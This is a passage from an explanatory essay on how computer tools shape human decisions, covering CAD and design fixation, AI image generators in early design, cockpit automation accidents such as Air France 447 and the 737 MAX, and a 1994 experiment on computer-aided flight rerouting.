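To find out whether other designers had the same experiences, Robertson and Radcliffe put a questionnaire online. They recruited people through personal contacts and CAD forums, and analysed 212 complete responses from 31 countries.

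Just over half of the respondents chose a statement that they often went beyond the requirements and aimed for perfection, which they could not do without such a powerful tool. About a quarter said the requirements alone determined their designs. Another 19 per cent said the limits of the tool, or of their skill with it, influenced the result. On bounded ideation, 17 per cent gave answers that suggested periods of low motivation.

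People who go beyond the requirements have more to decide, so CAD seems to have increased the number of decisions for about half of these users. But many of the added decisions concern details that nobody asked for.

The survey asked about premature fixation using the example of a team designing a hatch that must close reliably to keep high-pressure gas in a chamber. The team has tentatively chosen an electric motor to close it. Only 13 per cent of respondents said they would immediately build a highly structured model, with many linked parameters. The most common answer, at 45 per cent, was to start with a basic model and add the structure later.

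Respondents then had to imagine that they had built the structured model anyway, and that a few weeks later somebody suggested using a pneumatic cylinder instead. The cylinder would be simpler and have fewer ways to fail, but it would make their work on the model useless. Only 5 per cent said they would argue against the change.

| Answer | Constant CAD users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Go beyond the requirements | 59% | 41% |
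| Follow only the requirements | 21% | 31% |
| Build a highly structured model at once | 16% | 9% |
| Argue against the better concept | 7% | 1% |

The large difference in the last row is between about nine people and one, since the survey covered 124 constant users and 87 others. The survey also can't show whether constant use changes designers or whether certain designers look for jobs with a lot of CAD.

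The 5 per cent figure is probably too low. Respondents knew from the question that the new concept was better, which nobody knows for certain in a real meeting. To give the fixated answer, they also had to choose an option that begins "You argue strenuously against the change", and few people like to see themselves that way. More people answered "other" to this question than to any other in the survey. One of them wrote that without time for changes, "you are just stuck with the solution you have already completed", which is more or less what happened to the rocket team.

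Self-selection further complicates the result. People who visit CAD forums in their free time probably enjoy the software more than most, so they may report less boredom with it. They also tend to use it constantly, and constant users gave the fixated answer more often. Robertson and Radcliffe describe premature fixation as real but not widespread in their results, which fits their numbers better than their conclusion, where they list it among the "quite widespread" phenomena.

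One respondent claimed to be able to walk through a shop and often tell which software people had used to design a product. Tsai and Yang (2017), in *How It Is Made Matters*, tested a similar claim. They had designs that began as sketches, foam models or CAD models redrawn in one style. Designers who knew the three tools could still identify which one had been used for the original design more often than by chance.

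### Design fixation

Premature fixation is a special case of design fixation, which means sticking to a known idea so closely that it limits the search for others. David Jansson and Steven Smith demonstrated design fixation in experiments published in 1991. They gave two groups the same design problem and showed one group an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the designs from the group that saw the example resembled it more.

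Designers can become fixated on ideas without using a computer. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Thinking inside the box* summarises interviews with designers at innovation consultancies, who blamed fixation on commitment to early ideas, project constraints, and workplaces where people defend ideas because they own them. Designers who remembered past failures became more conservative, but those who remembered past fixation became better at noticing when it happened again.

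According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), design contests in which people can see the leading entries produce better work on average, but the work is much less original. The contest organiser therefore has to decide whether higher average quality is worth a narrower range of choices.

### Sketching, foam and CAD compared

If CAD encourages fixation, designers who start on paper should have more or better early ideas than those who start on a screen. The evidence for this is weaker than designers' strong opinions suggest.

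Vasantha et al. observed six designers in 18 sessions with three tools: a pen that recorded what they wrote on ordinary paper, a drawing tablet, and the CAD program Rhino together with Word or PowerPoint. The designers produced 28 concepts in total with the pen, 18 with the tablet and 22 with Rhino, but the choice of tool had no statistically significant effect on the number of concepts. The Rhino sessions took significantly longer, averaging about 71 minutes against 52 with the pen.

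Of the 22 concepts counted for Rhino, 13 were preliminary ideas, and the designers recorded all 13 in Word or PowerPoint. They used Rhino itself only to work out ideas they already had. Ten of the 13 came from a single session, so one person had a large effect on the totals in this small study.

Foam, like paper, is an alternative to CAD. In *Connections between the design tool, design attributes, and user preferences*, Häggman, Tsai and colleagues gave 18 expert designers a two-hour task and had each use only sketches, only foam or only CAD. Those with foam produced designs fastest. In 406 online responses, people also judged the foam designs more novel, more attractive and more comfortable to use. Foam is quick to cut and hard to make precise, so a designer loses little by throwing a piece away.

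In *A Study on the Role of Computer-aided Design in Design Creativity*, Parampalli Sreekanth and Viswanathan (2019) asked 63 first-year engineering students to design an innovative table in CAD. Students who had seen an elaborate example copied significantly more features than those who had seen a plain table or no example, even though the instructions forbade copying and creativity determined their grade. They also included as many new features as the other students, so the copied features did not replace new ones. The experiment shows that people fixate on examples while using CAD, but it can't show that CAD causes the fixation because no group worked on paper.

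### Generative design

Unlike the tools described so far, generative design has the program make the shape after a person describes what it must do. The engineer with the pipe would enter the positions of the hole and the screws, the load, the material, and any space that must stay empty. A common method then divides the available space into small cells, calculates how much each one contributes to the part's stiffness, removes material where it contributes least, and repeats. By varying the material or the manufacturing process, the program can produce dozens of brackets, many of which look more like bones than blocks.

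When a program generates the shapes for a bracket, the engineer has far more to choose from but draws none of them. She still makes a few important decisions, such as which loads to allow for and how to weigh grams against euros. The program ignores any requirement she leaves out. If the bracket is for a dairy and she forgets to specify that it has to be cleaned, the lightest shapes may be full of hollows that trap milk. If she enters two screw positions, the program won't propose a clip with one screw. It searches very widely, but only within her concept, which she can still change.

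### Image generators

Image generators such as Midjourney turn a written prompt into pictures. They don't calculate whether an object would work, so designers mostly use them for early ideas, when fixation is most harmful. The generators seem well suited to this stage, because a picture of a completely different concept takes no more work to produce than a variation on the current one.

In May 2023, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues in Melbourne tested whether AI image generators help designers (*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, 2024). They gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as possible for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a robot with 14 features such as an antenna, a square body and a heart. One third worked without help, one third could use Google's image search,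 and one third could use Midjourney. The fixation score was the share of the 14 features that reappeared in a sketch.

The results imply that a typical sketch repeated about three of the 14 features without help and nearly five with either tool. The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation was very strong, and the evidence for image search was almost as strong. The difference between the two tools was much smaller than the uncertainty around it. But the features include eyes, a mouth, arms and legs, so someone who draws a more complete figure after looking at pictures gets a higher fixation score, whether or not they are copying the robot.

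The evidence was weaker for the other measures. The researchers estimated a 76 per cent probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86 per cent probability that it reduced their variety. They considered the loss of originality negligible. Some later papers describe the experiment more dramatically. *Inkspire* (2025), for example, reports fewer and less varied ideas with the image generator than with image search, but image search had the larger estimated effect on both.

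The prompts help to explain what went wrong. They averaged three and a half words, and 44 per cent of them contained a word from the brief. More than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. Midjourney produced robots in response, and sketches made after participants saw robot-like pictures tended to repeat more of the example's features. One participant avoided robots by typing "goddess", but then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the pictures on the screen, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. Another went from asking for a dragon to asking for Einstein, and ended with an abstract figure unlike anything in the example. Both participants used the same tool, and only their prompts differed. Newer generators make much better pictures, but a prompt such as "a kind chatbot" will probably still produce a robot.

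In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between using generated and existing images. They had 36 students design a laboratory building unaided and then revise it. Half used the image generator DALL-E 3, and half searched a website of existing buildings. Eight judges saw no significant overall difference in the designs. Novices seemed to do better with the generator, but the judges' ratings were not very reliable and the groups were small. Students who used the generator also lost some general confidence in their own creativity, compared with those who searched.

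Other researchers have changed how people give instructions. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) built a tool that takes a drawing as the prompt and deliberately returns a rough picture, so that the designer still has something to work out. Nine design students tried it with drawings, with drawings and short labels, and with text alone. They tended to produce more ideas when they had to draw, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive. The students strongly preferred text. If that preference is typical, a tool that requires drawing may lose users to one that accepts text.

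*FocusGen* (2026) keeps the typing and adds a simulated focus group, whose members react to the design from different points of view and may contradict the designer's starting idea. It is meant to lead designers to ideas they would not have known to look for. If this works, the images on the screen become more varied, but the designer still has to choose among them. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) raises the possibility that people who see a grid of images form an impression of the average and choose something close to it. If so, showing designers a more varied grid could lead them to make a more conventional choice.

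Image and code generators also let people design who couldn't before. Patients or app users with an idea for a screen used to need a designer to turn it into a working prototype. The designer's taste shaped the result, but anyone could ask the designer which features they had added. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), participants used a generative tool instead. The researchers concluded that the tool had taken over part of the designer's role as go-between, which made it hard to tell which features the participants had wanted and which the tool had filled in.

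## Autopilots and flight management computers

An autopilot moves the controls of an aircraft in flight, and the crew may have only seconds to override it, whereas someone using a spreadsheet or CAD program can undo a result they dislike. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot near Paris in 1914. Its gyroscopes kept his biplane level while he held up his hands to show the crowd that he wasn't steering.

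### From holding a heading to flying a route

If a pilot sets a heading of 090 degrees (due east) while the aircraft is flying 080, the autopilot measures the difference, banks right, and reduces the bank as the difference shrinks. It similarly holds an altitude by raising or lowering the nose, while an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a speed. A flight director does the same calculations as the autopilot but only displays the result, and the pilot moves the controls to match.

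With these devices alone, a pilot still has to choose every heading. The flight management computer (FMC), which became common in new airliners in the 1980s, can supply them. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. Before departure, the crew enter a sequence of waypoints (named points on the map) with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and directs the aircraft to the next waypoint each time it reaches one.

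Modes link the two layers by determining what the autopilot is meant to achieve and where its target comes from. The mode names below are Boeing's, and other makers have close equivalents.

| Mode | What the autopilot does | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Heading select | Turns to a heading and holds it | The pilot, with a knob |
| Lateral navigation | Follows the programmed route | The FMC |
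| Vertical speed | Climbs or descends at a set rate | The pilot, with a knob |
| Vertical navigation | Follows the programmed altitudes and speeds | The FMC |
| Approach | Follows radio beams down to the runway | Transmitters on the ground |

If a controller asks the crew to turn to 120 degrees to avoid other traffic, a pilot turns the knob and selects the heading mode. The programmed route stays on the map display, but the aircraft does not follow it again until a pilot reselects lateral navigation. Some modes engage some time after the pilot selects them. For example, a pilot can arm the approach mode, and it takes over when the aircraft meets the beam.

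A small display shows which modes are active, and crews sometimes misread it or don't look. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines 747 strayed from its route into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization concluded ten years later that the crew had failed to notice that they had either left the autopilot in heading mode or selected the navigation mode too far from the route for it to engage.

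### What the crew decide during a descent

A jet from the early 1970s had an autopilot with a few simple modes but usually no flight management computer. To descend from 35,000 feet to 3,000 feet near an airport, its pilots could allow three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, or 96 miles, then add perhaps ten for slowing down and a few more for a tailwind.

| Decision | Without an FMC | With an FMC |
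|---|---|---|
| When to start down | The pilots work it out | The FMC calculates it, and the pilots check it roughly |
| How fast to descend | The pilots choose a speed | The FMC calculates an economical one, which the pilots can change |
| Where to turn | The pilots follow the chart, tune each radio beacon and set the next course | The FMC follows the route that the pilots entered and checked |
| How to hold the path | A pilot adjusts pitch and thrust, with some help from the autopilot | The pilots choose modes and watch what the aircraft does |
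| What to do if the runway changes | The pilots take out another chart and plan again | The pilots reprogram the FMC, or use simpler modes if time is short |

Crews now make far fewer decisions, mostly because they make fewer small corrections. Entering and checking a route involves fewer decisions, but a mistake in one of them may not show until an hour later. The trade-off between time and fuel has also largely left the cockpit. The FMC calculates its economical speeds from a cost index, the cost of an hour of flying time relative to the price of fuel, which the airline's office usually sets. The dispatcher with a pencil made the same trade-off for each of her routes.

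In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified it by the letter R. When they entered R, the FMC listed beacons with that identifier, but Rozo wasn't among them because the database stored it under its full name. They accepted the top entry, a beacon near Bogotá more than 100 miles away, and the autopilot turned towards it while the aircraft continued to descend. They noticed and turned back, but hit a mountain. Four of the 163 people on board survived. The order of the list, with the Bogotá beacon at the top, was decisional guidance in Silver's sense.

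Fewer people now share the decisions that remain. A long-distance airliner of the early 1950s could have two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator, which left a crew of three on the large jets of the 1970s. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure. On the Boeing 757 and 767 of the early 1980s, computers did most of this work and the two pilots did the rest. Pilots' unions objected, but a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that safety did not require a third crew member.

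Boeing's 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needed only two pilots, while earlier 747s also needed a flight engineer. Its cockpit had 365 lights, gauges and switches, down from 971. When a system fails, a display identifies the fault and often recommends what to do. The people who wrote those recommendations years earlier now make many of the choices that the flight engineer used to make.

### Hard and soft limits

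In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail and can limit how the aircraft responds. Airbus built hard limits into the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation, these limits prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), however far the pilot moves the controls. They also prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

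The Boeing 777, introduced in 1995, has soft limits. If the plane banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but the pilot can bank further by using extra force.

Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots react at once. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the wings allow, without having to judge where the stall begins. Boeing argues that designers can't foresee every emergency, so pilots should be able to override the limits when damaging the aircraft may be better than hitting the ground.

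Supporters of each design can point to a flight. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet off California. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. But hard limits might have prevented the roll. In 2009, a US Airways crew landed an A320 on the Hudson River after geese disabled both engines. US investigators found that the A320's limits allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, although the software also damped his last attempt to raise the nose.

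In Silver's terms, a hard limit is restrictiveness, and a soft limit is decisional guidance that takes physical effort to override. Neither takes away much of a crew's choice on an ordinary flight, because airline pilots hardly ever bank beyond 35 degrees. The two designs differ most in situations the designers did not anticipate. Hard limits also depend on sensors that can fail.

### Bainbridge's argument

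In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge's point about unused skills is one step in a longer argument. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes but took some of her examples from aircraft. Her argument has roughly these premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, mainly monitoring and takeovers.
2. A takeover demands more skill than normal operation, because the process is already behaving abnormally.
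3. Skill depends on practice. This is true of knowledge as well as physical skill, because people easily recall only what they use often.
4. Good decisions also require an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
5. Monitoring is a poor substitute for control. Even motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and they can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them.

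Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone who has been controlling the process all along could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

The third premise covers two forms of deskilling. Experienced people can forget how to do a task, and newcomers may never learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

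She also cited evidence that automation can free people to think. In a simulator study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more during emergencies with the aircraft itself, presumably because they didn't also have to steer. They reported planning in less depth when the conditions around the aircraft were abnormal.

### What pilots forget

Casner and colleagues tested pilots' skills in a NASA simulator of the 747-400. The 16 volunteers flew for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director. A second pilot in the simulator carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

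The pilots had kept most of their manual skill. When they flew towards the airport without an autopilot or flight director, they left their assigned course in only 1 of 48 cases. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

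They had much more difficulty navigating without the FMC, a skill none of them practised. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three descended below the minimum for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

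The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced instrument faults. Every pilot noticed a problem with the altimeter, yet 12 of the 16 still strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots slowed down so much that they set off the stall warning. Half of the group resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the other half had between four and thirteen. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better.

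About every two minutes during the normal parts of the flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 per cent without it. The pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do the same tasks themselves. But the correlation may also arise because some people are less attentive, both on ordinary flights and during a test.

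These results support Bainbridge's third premise more for knowledge than for physical skill. They can't show how much the pilots forgot, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. All 16 had also learned to fly without an autopilot or flight director, so the study can't show what happens to pilots who never learned that way.

A larger study found that physical skill fades too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, which may be why their pilots seemed to have lost little physical skill.

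An FAA working group reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 flights for its 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation, hesitated to intervene, and made mistakes with modes, programming and manual flying. But pilots also regularly dealt with equipment faults and other risks before these became serious, and accident statistics miss most of those decisions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that few procedures or automated systems would function without it.

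### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a set of rules without the hard limit that normally prevents a stall.

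The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mainly had to keep its pitch and thrust steady until the readings returned, which took less than a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled back on the stick. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling back for most of the fall, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

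The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody mentioned it. Later it stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of takeover. The hard limits may have made it more difficult, because a pilot used to an aircraft that can't stall may be slow to believe that it has stalled. But automation didn't make the outcome inevitable, since crews of the A330 and the similar A340 had lost their airspeed readings in cruise on more than a dozen other occasions and kept control.

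Since 2019, the FAA has required airlines to train pilots in stall recovery, flying without reliable airspeed, and manual arrivals and departures.

### The 737 MAX

The Air France crew knew that their autopilot had disconnected, but the pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash had never heard of the system that was pushing the plane's nose down.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wings.

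During development, Boeing raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The system could also activate again a few seconds after a pilot corrected it. At Boeing's request, the FAA's training specialists agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing how much Boeing had extended it. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

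The company assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS to deal with a failure. It expected them to notice the tail surface moving when it shouldn't and follow a memorised procedure for switching off the motor that moved it. A Lion Air crew did this on 28 October 2018. The next day, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

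On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column triggered a switch that stopped the trim motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, bypassed that switch. Boeing had given pilots the final say on the 777, but this change removed a familiar way for 737 pilots to override the automation.

Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to turn the tail surface back by hand. When they switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

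Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to fly again with software that compares both sensors, activates once per event, and never moves the tail surface further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. Being able to override the original software had been of little use to pilots who didn't know what they were overriding or how strongly it would act.

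### Fewer decisions and fewer accidents

Flying became much safer over the same decades, despite these automation-related accidents. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977. With Jan Reig Torra, he estimated one death per 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 between the two periods.

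Automation is part of the reason flying has become safer, but nobody can say exactly how much it contributed, because engines also became more reliable, aircraft gained warnings about nearby terrain and other traffic, and training and air traffic control improved. Airbus's accident statistics show lower rates for each new generation of airliners, with especially few losses of control in fly-by-wire aircraft. Airbus has an interest in that comparison, and newer aircraft also tend to fly for better-equipped airlines.

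Bainbridge's argument is compatible with the safety record. Suppose crews without automation face 100 dangerous situations in 100,000 flights and mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing one accident. If automation reduces the 100 situations to one, but out-of-practice crews mishandle 5 per cent, there will be one accident in two million flights. Flying would be twenty times safer even though crews were five times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation. Better training could reduce accidents further.

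### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed reducing the cockpit crew again. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), extended minimum-crew operations aim to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now often carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting.

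The report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers rest periods of 120 to 150 minutes. Sleepiness after waking can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot called back in an emergency might be unable to help at first. In simulator trials, pilots had to wait 15 minutes after waking before joining any decision, and most found this rule hard to follow. Crews had difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had lost track of the flight. Bainbridge's fourth premise applies here to a pilot who was asleep.

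Rutten and colleagues found no adequate replacement for a second pilot who checks the first pilot's work and notices if that person becomes ill. The pilot flying also couldn't leave the seat, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. Manufacturers had not supplied details of some of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't assess how well they would work.

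EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. It first wants evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial with two pilots. As Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the agency originally planned to decide in 2027.

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any turbojet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The US Code of Federal Regulations also requires at least two for airlines. In *RCO Update*, an article for the pilots' union ALPA, Francis (2025) reports that supporters of reduced crews submitted no working paper to that year's ICAO assembly. The union credits its own campaign and expects the idea to return. Its members have jobs as well as safety at stake, while manufacturers and airlines could save money with smaller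 crews. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign in December 2026, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

The FAA has also become stricter about some small business jets. Since 1984 it had granted exemptions that allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions in September because of safety concerns and widespread failure to follow their conditions. A month later, the head of the FAA said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could justify considering a new route to single-pilot approval (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026).

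## One flight-planning task tried with three computer aids

An experiment from the early 1990s gave pilots the same problems and weather data and varied only the computer's help. It therefore comes closer to showing how a cockpit design affects pilots' choices, which the safety record can't show. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around storms. The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a program and asked them to think aloud as they worked.

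### The three versions

The program ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with storms, clouds and winds, current and forecast for an hour ahead. The other showed a route leg by leg in a kind of spreadsheet, and compared the arrival time, remaining fuel and distance of up to four routes.

In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on each waypoint he wanted to fly through, and the program filled in the fuel, the arrival times and the most economical altitudes. In the search version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the program would find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version did all this and also displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain as soon as the case began. The pilot was told in a note that he could accept this route, keep the original plan or develop his own.

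Each version kept every function of the one before. In Silver's terms, restrictiveness fell from the first version to the third while decisional guidance increased. A pilot with the automatic version could do everything a pilot with the sketching version could, so if he considered fewer routes, the program hadn't prevented him from considering more.

All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version did what the left column describes. A pilot counted as exploring a type of route if he had a specific example of it on the screen, such as one passing north of the storm.

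| | Sketching | Search | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one type of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: explored more than one type of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one type of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
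| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored more than one type of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Case 1: a closer look at the storm

In the first case, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so the pilots had to go around. All 30 went north. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took it, while most of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm.

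The sketchers' final choices also varied more. Two sketchers chose the computer's route without having seen it, six made a wider detour, and two did neither. The entropy of their choices is 1.37 bits if the last two count as a third group, 1.57 if each counts separately, and 0.72 if they count with the wider detours. The other 20 pilots split 18 to two, which gives 0.47 bits if the two exceptions count as one group and 0.57 if each counts separately. The sketchers' entropy is higher under any of these groupings, even though the wider detours count as one route and were not all identical.

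Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single waypoint. A sketcher who reached it had to choose whether to continue north of the storm or start turning south towards Chicago. He zoomed in on the map to decide and saw that the southern leg passed close to the forecast storm, so he wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One sketcher said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

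Most of the pilots with a computed route looked at it on the map of the whole country, checked the time and fuel, and found it satisfactory. They never had to decide anything at that waypoint, so they had less reason to examine the storm's edge.

The counts of explored routes understate what some pilots considered. One pilot with the automatic version talked about the winds on a southern detour but never drew it, so he counts as having explored only the north. The narrower range did no harm in this case. Layton and colleagues judged both the computer's route and the wider detours reasonable, and the computer's route left the original plan at a fuel-efficient point that two of the sketchers missed.

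### Case 2: the wind that some sketchers missed

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the pilots could pass north or south of another line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never opened the wind display.

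The pilots with the search version were even less thorough. Only three looked at the winds, yet nine went north. They did better because the computer gave them a good route, partly by luck. The search function looked for the shortest route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the two detours as nearly equal in length. The program had therefore not chosen the northern route for its winds, although it included them when calculating the fuel.

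### Case 3: a poor suggestion

The researchers chose the third case because the program handled it badly. Storms were scattered along the route from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, it first suggested going east, between two severe thunderstorms that could easily merge. A western route was clearly better, and the program proposed one if the pilot said he would accept light turbulence and rain.

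Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with three in the search group and one of the ten sketchers. Nine of the ten in the automatic group had explored more than one type of route, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route had considered another type. The difference may therefore not be automation bias, though it looks like it. The sketchers chose the eastern route less often, even though half of them had explored only one type.

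According to Layton and colleagues, several pilots saw the suggested eastern route, produced a western route for comparison, and checked the west for turbulence. They rejected the western route solely because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. With no other plausible route in mind, they went back to the eastern one. One later said he preferred the western route. A pilot in the search group also found turbulence in the west, but he raised the altitude of the affected leg and went west.

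Comparing the routes on forecast turbulence was also bound to favor the eastern one unfairly, because the program had found it by excluding all forecast turbulence. The route's weakness was what might happen if the forecast was wrong, and the pilots who accepted it showed no sign of having considered this.

Working leg by leg made sketchers notice the storm's edge in Case 1, but it did not always help, either. The sketcher who went east asked himself at each waypoint which next leg looked safest. He avoided some storms near the start, and each later choice followed from that one, so he never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. He too said afterwards that the west was better.

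Sketching a route was hard in this case. Two pilots made six attempts each before they settled on one. Another sketched a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which would have burned 24 per cent more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

Case 3 also shows how much entropy depends on how the routes are categorized. If the only categories are "the computer's eastern route" and "any other", the sketchers split one to nine and score 0.47 bits, while the automatic group splits four to six and scores 0.97. But the sketchers' routes were much more varied than those of either other group, and the score doesn't reflect this because nine of their routes fall into one category.

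### Case 4: a matter of judgment

The last case had fewer plausible routes. A single storm near Dallas, drifting slowly northeast, threatened a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north was slightly quicker, while going south took three more minutes and used about 2 per cent more fuel but kept the aircraft away from the storm's path. Ten pilots went south, 17 went north, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude.

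More of the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, but the difference could have been due to chance. Layton and colleagues found no objective way to say which pilots were right, because the pilots weighed fuel against risk differently. A program that chose for everyone would also have made that trade-off for them. The researchers concluded that people need to be able to create their own alternatives even when the computer offers some.

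### How far to trust the numbers

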